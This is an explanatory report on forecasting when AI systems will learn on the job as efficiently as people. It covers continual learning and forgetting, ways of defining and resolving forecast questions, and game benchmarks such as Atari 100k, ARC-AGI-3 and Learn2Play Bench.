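# Forecasting when AI will learn as well as people do in real work

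## What it means for a machine to learn as well as a person

Human-level learning is the ability to reach a given skill with no more experience and feedback than a person would need. New employees show how fast people learn. De Grip, Sauermann and Sieben (2016), in *The Role of Peers in Estimating Tenure-Performance Profiles*, followed 284 new agents at a Dutch phone company's call centre and measured how long they took per call. The agents performed 48% better after six months than in their first month, and 64% better after a year. At that rate, a call that took a beginner six minutes would take about four after six months. Quality seems to have slipped a little as speed rose, though De Grip and colleagues judge the gain larger than the loss. Most of this learning comes early. The economist Andrew Weiss found no noticeable improvement among newly hired production workers after the first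 six months.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no such curve. Whatever a user teaches it on Monday, it starts Tuesday's session with the same internal numbers. The software around the model may give it notes from earlier conversations, and the developer may release a better version some months later, but the model itself does not change with use.

Forecasters want to know when AI will learn better on the job because they disagree about how much poor learning holds it back. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that it is the main thing keeping capable models from doing employees' work. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, quotes people who doubt this. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suspects the problem is easier than it looks, and the researcher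 Nathan Lambert expects that making present systems bigger will be enough.

### Performing like a person and learning like one

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could probably learn bookkeeping too. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same conclusion, because its programmers may have built it only for chess. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) used this example in *On the Measure of Intelligence* to distinguish skill from the efficiency with which a learner acquires it. He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task if they supply enough training data or built-in knowledge. Human-level performance therefore means only that a system matches a person's results, however much training it needed.

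New agents at the call centre worked about 24 hours a week and averaged roughly five and a half minutes a call, so an agent could take at most 7,000 calls in six months. Suppose a program matched the six-month agent after training on recordings of five million calls, and the company then changed its tariffs and billing software. The agent would be slow for a week or two. The program would need a large batch of recordings about the new tariffs, which wouldn't exist because customers wouldn't have made those calls yet.

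Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, measured in hours of play, examples or attempts. A performance target becomes a learning target when it limits that experience. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers, includes one such target among its milestones: beating novices at half of a set of Atari video games after 20 minutes of play. The milestone would be far easier without the time limit.

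Any comparison between how well a person and a machine learn has to specify which earlier experience counts, and a different choice can reverse the answer. The average new agent in the Dutch study was 26 years old and had been talking to people since early childhood. A language model has also been trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone puts it to work.

### Weights, training and forgetting

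A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network affects the others. The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as typical examples, which mean nothing to a human reader. The weights start out random. In training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually adjust the weights further, partly by using human ratings of the model's answers, and freeze them before release. After that, telling the model that it did a good job changes none of its weights, as Transformer points out.

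Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. In their account, the engineers do the learning. They collect new data, decide what to keep and build the next model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the interval between these central updates at weeks to months.

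Models can improve within a session, so "essentially nothing" is too strong if that counts as learning. If a user pastes in three invoices coded the way the accounts department likes, a good model will probably code the fourth the same way. This is in-context learning, in which the model improves by using its input, without any change to its weights. The maximum size of the input is called the context window. Transformer reports windows of one to two million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and estimates that two million tokens equal about 25 novels. Software can extend this further by saving notes in a database and adding the relevant ones to later inputs, which is how a chatbot appears to remember its user. Forecasters disagree partly about whether good notes could ever add up to six months of experience, so "learning on the job" here means getting better at a particular job by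 doing it and receiving feedback, whatever the mechanism.

Continual learning, one candidate mechanism, means repeatedly updating a model's weights from new experience without losing earlier abilities. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds the aim that knowledge should transfer between tasks. For example, an agent that has learned the billing system should learn refunds faster.

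The obvious way for a model to keep learning is to keep training it, but new training overwrites old abilities, often suddenly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trace it to every task sharing the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with a new task also disturbs what those weights did before. They taught a small model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone.

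O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether new lessons survive the lessons that follow them. They invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it gets cold, and trained twenty of them one at a time into a model with about four billion weights. They then asked new questions about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had trained each fact by repeating the same statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples of each fact (rewordings, questions and answers, consequences). The original model scored 91% with the fact in its prompt, but those answers were graded more leniently, so the gap between 46% and 91% somewhat overstates the difference.

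O'Neill and colleagues found that whether a model retained an old fact depended on how they trained the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had trained the old one. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the old fact when ten repetitive lessons followed it, and 44% to 48% when ten varied lessons did. Even facts the model could no longer use left a trace in its weights. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it still typically kept more than half of the increase in likelihood that training had given the plain statement of that fact.

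An article from IBM describes three broad kinds of remedy for forgetting. Researchers can replay old material alongside the new, limit changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, or give the network extra capacity for new ones. Replay works, but the amount of material to rehearse grows with experience. Lin and colleagues built a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots most specific to each new fact, which cut the drop in performance on old questions from 89% to 11%. This suggests that severe forgetting comes from particular methods and is not inevitable. However, their model had 1.3 billion weights, while Transformer mentions an estimate of a trillion for one of Google's flagship models. Greater size may not help, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger language models forgot more.

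In November 2026, a team from six American universities announced that a model had edited its own weights directly and raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, whereas an employee is expected to retain what they learn from one day to the next. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication.

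Developers also have reasons other than forgetting to keep weights frozen. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, notes that customers trust a model because they expect what worked yesterday to work today, and a model that kept learning could behave differently for each of them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, worries that the results of safety tests done before release might no longer hold. A company could therefore hesitate to use continual learning even if it had a method that worked.

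### Benchmarks, deployed performance and adoption

Most evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers like them because they are easy to repeat and the same for everyone. Deployed performance is what a system achieves in ordinary use, taking into account checking, corrections, failures and cost, and it can differ greatly from benchmark scores. Chollet gives the example of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where winning models often fit the contest so closely that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it.

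A model's speed advantage on a benchmark can shrink greatly when people have to check and correct its work. In a hypothetical example, a person answers a customer's letter in six minutes, while a model drafts an answer in one minute and gets 90% of them right. If a supervisor takes four minutes to check each draft and a person takes six minutes to rewrite each one that fails, the average letter takes 5.6 minutes, including the model's time. On a benchmark, the model would be six times as fast as a person, but the office would save only about 7% of the time per letter.

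Dupoux and colleagues argue that a bigger training set alone cannot close this gap, because real workplaces keep changing and always produce cases missing from the training data. A new hire who meets an unfamiliar case usually handles it better the second time, so the supervisor checks less, but a model that does not improve has to be checked indefinitely.

A task is feasible for AI if a system could do it, whether or not organisations have adopted such a system. Grace and colleagues asked the researchers they surveyed to count a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not it would choose to. For their broadest questions, they added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If hardly any AI systems are learning on the job in some future year, that is stronger evidence about adoption than about feasibility.

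### How to state a forecast of a date

Nobody knows when machines will learn on the job as well as people, so a usable forecast spreads probability over many years. Let F(t) be the probability that this has happened by the end of year t. F never decreases, and the probability that the event happens in year t is F(t) − F(t − 1). Forecasters usually summarise F by the years in which it reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

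In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents received the probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. These numbers are old and concern a different event from human-level learning, but they illustrate how to read a forecast. The curve puts 40% of the probability between the two dates, or about 2 percentage points a year, and 50% after 2047 or on "never".

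Such a forecast should change as time passes, even without other news. Suppose the event has not happened by the end of 2027. The forecaster must remove the 10% probability assigned to the period up to then and rescale the rest, which leaves a 40/90, or 44%, chance that the event happens by 2047. The 50% point therefore moves later. Forecasters have to make modest delays like this to stay consistent, although people often mock those whose dates keep receding, and are sometimes right to.

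The 50% point alone does not show how uncertain a forecaster is. Two forecasters may both name 2035, but if one puts the 10% and 90% points at 2030 and 2045 and the other at 2027 and 2100, they should make very different plans. Patel offered an even bet on 2032 for AI that learns white-collar work as a human does and called his distributions "super wide", but he did not give his 10% and 90% points. A forecaster who puts more than 10% on "never" has no 90% point.

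"Median forecast" also has two meanings. For one forecaster, it is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening. For a panel, it is the middle of the members' answers. If three people say 2030, 2036 and 2080, the panel's median is 2036, and it would still be 2036 if the third person had said 2300. Averaging the members' full probability curves, as Grace and colleagues did, allows the third person's greater doubt to affect the result, so the same panel can yield two different years depending on the method used.

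## Defining the event to be forecast

A small change in the definition of an event can move its forecast date by years. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outdo people at every task, and others when machines would outdo people in every occupation. The two groups' 50% dates were about 70 years apart. The definitions may not explain the whole gap, because only the second group had first considered particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. A single forecaster can also give different dates for similar events. Patel's 50% date for AI that learns white-collar work is four years later than his 50% date for AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish.

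A definition of human-level learning has to specify which people set the standard, how much experience they and the AI each get, and what training the AI may have had beforehand. It also has to specify the range of tasks, the required reliability, the cost limit, who judges the result, and whether the forecast is for when such AI becomes feasible or when it is adopted.

### Four learning milestones

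The surveys by Grace's group, AI Impacts, include four milestones that limit the AI's experience. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers about them in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 survey used almost the same wording.

| Milestone | What the system must do | Experience allowed | Rule on other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new computer game | Play a randomly selected game, possibly a difficult one, "about as well as a human novice" | Less than 10 minutes of game time | "The system may train on other games" |
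| Atari | "Outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games" | 20 minutes of training play | "no game specific knowledge" |
| One picture | Recognise a new object in real scenes and varied settings as well as a typical person can | One labelled image | May train on labelled images of other objects |
| Go | "Defeat the best Go players" | As many games as those players have played | None |

The human standard ranges from a novice to the best players in the world. According to the survey, DeepMind's AlphaGo probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the Go champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. To meet the standard for Go, a system would therefore have to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo played.

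The sentence allowing training on other games makes the new-game milestone much easier. A system that has spent 10,000 hours on 500 other games (almost 14 years for a person playing two hours a day) still qualifies if it learns the 501st in ten minutes. Without that sentence, the system might have only those ten minutes to learn everything, including things a human novice already knows, such as that ladders are for climbing and that falling is usually bad. Allowing other games is arguably fairer, and it resembles the position of a new employee, who arrives with years of school and other jobs behind them.

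The Atari milestone has no such sentence. It rules out knowledge of the particular game, but a respondent could assume either that the system starts from nothing or that it has practised on other games. Two respondents who read it differently would be forecasting different events.

Web-scale training has also made some of the wording out of date. AI Impacts' example of a new object is a platypus, but a current image model has almost certainly been trained on many pictures of platypuses, so recognising another would not show that it can learn from a single picture. A fair test now needs an object that could not have been in the model's training data.

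The survey milestone closest to the Dutch call centre requires a system to provide phone banking as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans". It doesn't limit how much experience the system can learn from, so a system could meet it after training on every call the bank had ever recorded.

### Patel's six-month test

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel set a workplace test, which is whether AI can pick up any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". His example is an AI video editor that, after six months on the job, should understand his preferences, the channel and the audience as well as a human editor would, and be able to act on that understanding.

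This test clearly requires learning, but it gives the AI and the person the same amount of time without limiting how much experience either can use. A human editor might finish 50 videos in six months, while an AI could produce thousands of drafts. Patel also expects copies of a model to pool what they learn in different jobs. An AI editor that drew on feedback from 10,000 other channels might satisfy him as an employer, despite needing far more experience than a person.

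It is also unclear how much the way a model learns matters. One reply to the essay describes a stopgap in which developers retrain a model every week, and eventually every day, partly on records of its work. The resulting editor might understand the channel well after six months, but few people would call the process seamless. Patel expects companies to release "a broken early version" of continual learning before one that learns like a human, so people could disagree for some time about whether the event had happened.

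Patel's example may be much easier to meet than his general statement. Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied to the essay, thinks simple fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and a little trial-and-error training would solve Patel's podcasting problems. If so, an AI could pass as a video editor well before it could learn every kind of white-collar job. The example also has no cost limit, and Patel would know which editor was the AI when he judged it.

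### Definitions of AGI with and without learning

Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the mental work people do. These forecasts can be poor evidence about when AI will learn as well as people do, because a system may qualify as AGI without learning anything after its release.

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, has two well-known AGI questions. The easier one requires some learning. In an older wording of *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a system must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. That limit is 300 times as long as the 20 minutes in AI Impacts' Atari milestone. The system must also reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, with fewer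 than ten SAT exams in its training data. The other two conditions are a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and a test of language understanding, and neither limits how much experience the system can have.

A rule like the exam limit can become hard to check over time. Developers now train models on so much web text that few could show that the text contained fewer than ten SAT exams. The question could therefore stay open for years because of poor records, regardless of what the models can learn.

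The harder question has no learning condition. It requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to unmask it, assemble a detailed model Ferrari, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The play-money betting site Manifold copied these terms in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A judge could introduce some learning by teaching the participants an invented card game, but a model's context window could hold two hours of conversation and probably not six months of work.

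Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* points out that a rigid model that cannot create new abilities for itself might still qualify. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as both too strict and too loose. A system could do remote office jobs but fail to build the car, because robotics lags behind other fields. Another system might meet every condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

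The conditions also require little reliability, since one successful demonstration is enough for the car and for the Turing test. Suppose a robot assembles the car correctly in 2% of attempts, which is too rarely for any employer to accept. If its developer tries 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The AGI definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is much closer to employment. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The standard is how well people performed in 2025, so it won't rise as workers get better tools. The system must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

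This definition doesn't explicitly require learning either. A developer could spend years training a system on every occupation before release. To outperform an experienced employee, the system may still have to learn about a particular firm, but the definition doesn't limit how much experience it can use to do so. The 90% threshold also leaves out a tenth of the tasks, which might include adapting to a new client or new rules.

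The choice of cost limit alone can move the date by years. Suppose that in 2030 an AI can do a job for five times the cost of a person, and that its cost then halves every year. It meets the Forecasting Research Institute's limit immediately, but takes about 2.3 years (log₂ 5) to become as cheap as the person. If the limit also covered the cost of checking and correcting the AI's work, the delay could be longer, because supervisors' wages don't fall that fast.

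Requiring a system to be commercially available is a stricter test than feasibility, since an unreleased laboratory system wouldn't count, but a weaker test than adoption, since nobody has to buy it.

The two organisations also use different judges. On Metaculus, a confident and credible statement from the developer can settle either question, even though the developer has an interest in the answer. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts can vote. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether more than half of its own expert panel will agree that AGI exists, so its forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as technological progress. In the discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which concerns the same panel, one contributor notes that researchers often ask about other people's views to get more honest answers. That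 helps only if respondents understand whose view they are predicting.

### Three ways a definition can fail

A definition that allows unlimited prior training can turn a learning test back into a performance test. An AI already trained on ten years of an insurer's files might handle that insurer's claims very well in its first week. Greenblatt expects developers to get around poor sample efficiency in roughly this way, by building many practice tasks, using far more data than a person sees, and training once for all copies. He thinks AI will probably fully automate AI research before it matches the most efficient human learners. If he is right, AI could reach human-level performance well before it can learn as well as people do.

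Banning all prior training would be no better, since the human hire has had an education. A reasonable compromise is to allow general training but exclude training on material from the particular workplace.

A test can also fail because developers rehearse it. A robotics company that knew about the model Ferrari could practise on that kit for years, and its success would be little evidence that its robot could assemble a flat-pack wardrobe. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the hosts say that scores on most benchmarks approach the maximum within months, and that very good benchmarks last perhaps a year or two. Real progress can also raise scores this quickly, so high scores don't prove rehearsal. But a question about the 2030s shouldn't depend on a public set of problems from the 2020s. Developers would find it much harder to rehearse for unfamiliar workplaces chosen after training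 has finished.

The last kind of failure is changing the standard after a system has met it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls that chess was once such a standard, until a computer that couldn't even play checkers met it. People then had good reason to look for a better test. But if they change the terms of an existing forecast, nobody can tell whether it was right. They should settle the original question on its original terms and open a new question for the better test.

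Standards can become easier too. Manifold's copy of the harder Metaculus question required at least 75% on every subject in the exam set, as well as a 90% average. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, saved in March 2026, requires only the average. Comparing the question's forecasts across years therefore requires checking which wording applied to each, because a move to an earlier date might partly reflect an easier test.

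### A worked question that can be settled

The following question is an original illustration, and no survey or forecasting site uses it. It turns "learns a white-collar job as fast as a new hire" into a trial with these rules:

- The organisers use five occupations: customer-service agent, accounts clerk, insurance claims handler, paralegal and video editor. They draw ten willing employers for each by lot.
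- Each employer hires one person with less than a year's experience in the occupation and starts one AI system on the same day. The person may use ordinary office software but no AI assistant.
- The developer finishes all general training before the draw and uses no private material from the employers. After that, the system may learn only from its own work at one employer, and copies may not share lessons.
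- The person and the AI get the same handbook, files and introductory training. They then handle the same number of cases and receive the same amount of feedback from a supervisor, up to two hours a week.
- In month six, both complete the same 40 new cases. Experienced workers compare each pair of results without knowing which is the AI's. The AI gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and a result with a serious error loses to one without.
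- The AI passes an occupation if it gets at least 45% of the available points across the ten employers. It must pass four of the five occupations.
- Over the six months, the AI may cost no more than the person. Its cost includes computing, checking, corrections and any engineer's time.
- A fresh copy of the AI, with only the starting material, attempts the same cases. If it also reaches 45%, the organisers replace the cases with ones that depend more on experience at that employer.

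The trial includes a fresh copy of the AI because a score in month six measures performance, which need not come from learning. An AI might know enough general accounting on its first day to match an employee who has been there six months, without learning anything about the company. Replacing the easy cases makes the trial depend on knowledge of the company, such as which supplier always sends its invoices twice.

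The pass mark is 45% because a mark of 50% would usually fail an AI exactly as good as the new hires. Suppose luck in the choice of employers, people and cases gives the score for each occupation a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and is independent across occupations. With a 50% pass mark, an AI as good as the new hires would pass a given occupation half the time, and would pass at least four of the five occupations in only 19% of trials. With a 45% pass mark, it would pass each occupation about 84% of the time and the trial about 82% of the time. A clearly worse AI, averaging 40%, would pass the trial less than 1% of the time.

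The trial is less informative about rare, ruinous mistakes. An AI that makes one in every 1,000 cases, on average, has a 67% chance of making none in an occupation's 400 cases. An employer who cares about such mistakes would need a much longer trial.

The date of the event is the day the successful system starts work, although nobody can confirm its success until at least six months later. The trial needs 50 workplaces, so perhaps nobody will pay for it. In that case, a panel of five people votes every December on whether an existing system would more likely than not pass, which keeps the question about feasibility rather than funding. The panel members are named when the question opens.

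A forecaster interested in adoption could ask when AI systems will fill a tenth of the vacancies in these five occupations. That might happen later than the event in the worked question if companies are slow to change, or earlier if they fill vacancies with cheap systems that never learn on the job.

The date also depends on how many occupations AI must pass in. Suppose AI would first pass in the five occupations in 2029, 2031, 2032, 2036 and 2045. A question requiring any one occupation would give 2029, the worked question would give 2036, and a question requiring all five would give 2045.

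## Comparing how fast AI and people learn new games

Games provide most of the direct comparisons between human and AI learning, because software can count every attempt and keep score. Researchers can pick a level of skill, measure how much experience the program and the person each need to reach it, and divide the program's amount by the person's. Or they can give both the same amount of experience and compare their scores.

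The board game Go illustrates the first method. AlphaGo played about 2,000 times as many games as the 50,000 in Lee Sedol's lifetime, based on figures from Grace and colleagues. This ratio is rough, partly because AlphaGo had already passed Lee's level when it beat him four games to one in March 2016 (Plaat 2026, *Learning to Play*) and may have reached that level after far fewer games. The count also leaves out the recorded human games that AlphaGo first learned from and the other people's games that Lee studied. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules, played 4.9 million games against itself, and then beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. It played 98 times as many games as Lee, so the ratio fell about twentyfold in under two years.

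For the second method, researchers usually put scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%:

score = 100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

If random play scores 100 points, the person 1,100 and the program 600, the program is 50% of the way from random play to the person's score. The two methods can give different results. A program that learns quickly for an hour and then stops improving may score well at one hour, but it will never reach expert level, so it has no finite ratio for that level.

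### Atari: from 924 hours to two

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, which learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels. It estimated how many points each joystick action would lead to, and adjusted its estimates towards the points it got. According to Grace and colleagues, it outperformed professional testers on 47% of the games. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that it trained for about 924 hours per game. The human tester had practised for about two, so the program had roughly 460 times as much experience.

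Lake and colleagues studied Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. After 924 hours of play, the deep Q-network was below 10% of the tester's level. A later version reached 83% after the same amount of play, but only 46% after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours and less than 3.5% after two hours. Random play reaches about 1.5%.

Other researchers then limited how long a program could play each game. In Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019, a program gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so this comes to about 1 hour 51 minutes of play per game, close to the tester's two hours.

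EfficientZero (2021) was the first program to beat the tester's typical score within that limit. It did so by learning a model of each game and planning inside it:

1. One part of the network reduces the screen to a compact list of numbers.
2. Another part predicts how an action will change those numbers and how many points it will bring.
3. A third part estimates how promising each situation is and which actions are worth trying.
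4. Before each move, the program tries many sequences of actions in this learned model and chooses a move that leads to good results.

The imagined moves don't count as experience, so a program with a good model can predict that a jump ends in the water without making the jump. Learning a good model from two hours of play is hard because points are rare at first, so EfficientZero also learns from moves that score nothing. It compares the situation it predicted with the one that appeared and adjusts its weights to shrink the difference. It also goes back over old recordings with its newest model, which produces better training material from the same two hours of play.

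*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) reports that EfficientZero's mean score across 26 games was 194% of the tester's, and its median was 109%. The median is more informative because a few very high scores can inflate a mean. A median of 109% means the program beat the tester on at least 13 games. It did so with 1/500 as much play as the deep Q-network, but it still scored far below the tester on Frostbite.

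*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer et al., 2023) also reached about the tester's level, but without planning ahead. It used a larger network and trained it many times on each stretch of play. EfficientZero V2 (2024) kept the planning and raised the median to about 129%.

### What people already know about games

EfficientZero starts each game with random weights, while the tester has played games before and has seen ladders, doors and ice. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such experience helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then made versions that worked the same way but looked different. One replaced the familiar pictures with plain coloured blocks. In others, objects that behaved alike looked different, or the background hid which patches were objects.

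People finished the original game in under two minutes, but they needed about 20 minutes with nearly all the cues removed. A program that learned by trial and error took about as long on most of the altered versions as on the original, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders. Removing the cues therefore cut the ratio of the program's time to people's time roughly tenfold. Knowing that the screen contains objects, and that objects are worth visiting, helped people more than recognising any particular object.

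Much of the 460-fold difference might come from what people learned in childhood, so the early Atari ratios are a poor measure of how well people's learning mechanism compares with a program's. For a forecast about jobs, though, both people and programs should keep what they already know. Large language models have reversed programs' old disadvantage in prior knowledge, since they are trained on far more text than any person has read. The problem now is to find games that their training hasn't already covered.

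### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation built a set of such games and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026).

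The designers allowed only very basic prior knowledge, such as that objects persist, things bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions like green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for some introductory levels.

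The score for each level depends on how many moves the model makes in the game, which are called actions. Thinking doesn't count as an action. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model gets (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level that the model doesn't finish counts as zero.

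The official tests stop a model when it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A model that finished every level just inside this limit would score 4%. The best model at launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it must have failed most of the games outright.

People did less well than the claim that they can solve 100% of the games suggests. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished. The baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. momom2, a forum commenter, compares this to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That seems too harsh for a test that openly selects games people can solve. But a randomly chosen tester would score well below 100%, so a model that scores 100% is better than a typical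 person.

The baseline has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the first version used the second-best of the ten testers as its baseline. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.25% on that version.

Scores rose slowly and then very fast. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All four models used the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

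ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra scored 99.9% on another harness. The two harnesses differ mostly in what the model remembers. On the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. If it works out on move 20 that blue blocks open the gate and doesn't write this down, it has to work it out again. The second harness keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when the conversation gets long. On this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

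OpenAI had made the case for this with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That is a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title reports a threefold one, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Chollet responded to OpenAI's results that general settings are fair if any customer can use them and nobody made them for the benchmark.

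ARC Prize reasonably treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies. The 99.9% is more relevant for comparing AI with people, because people don't forget their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that people and models got the same instructions.

With its reasoning retained, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The notes it used for planning help explain this result. They recorded where objects were, what each control did and the order of its next moves in a compact code. Astra wrote this model of the game during play with its weights fixed, whereas EfficientZero had to adjust its weights over 100,000 actions to build one.

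The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost about $18 per game, including the bonus for finishing, so the model cost about 19 times as much.

Developers could also have trained their models on similar games once the format was public. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The new test's private games are deliberately different from its public ones, which reduces this risk.

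Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on an independent test than it did on ARC. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the test, Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this kind of puzzle game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra hasn't been tested this way, so it isn't clear how much of its 99.9% score would carry over to more unusual games.

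### Learn2Play Bench

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within one game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement over repeated attempts, which is closer to learning on the job. It uses 20 text games, written for the benchmark, with hidden and often silly rules. In one office game, employees are promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch and not for working hard, so a model that relies on what it has read about offices will do badly.

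Players got five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest. Ten games were identical on every attempt, and the other ten changed the characters, menus or layouts but kept the same underlying rules. The researchers ran each AI agent three times per game. They also recruited 21 to 30 college students per game and paid them extra for the highest scores. The students couldn't use code or AI. In the results below, 100 is a reference score, which for most games is the best possible. The gain is the improvement from the first two or three attempts to the last two or three.

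| Player | Best score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between attempts | 53.4 | −5.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | +10.4 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses that let a model run commands and keep files. The row without memory is a control. That agent couldn't carry anything from one attempt to the next, and its scores didn't rise, so the other agents' gains probably came from experience and not from luck or the model's general knowledge.

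As Li and colleagues stress, top human players beat every agent. Their human score of 84.3 combines results from different people, because they picked the best of more than 20 students separately for each game, after seeing the scores. They compared this with each agent's average over three runs. The average student scored below every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode, and improved less than half as much as the strongest agents. On this evidence, the best agents learn small text games better than a typical student and about as well as a very good one.

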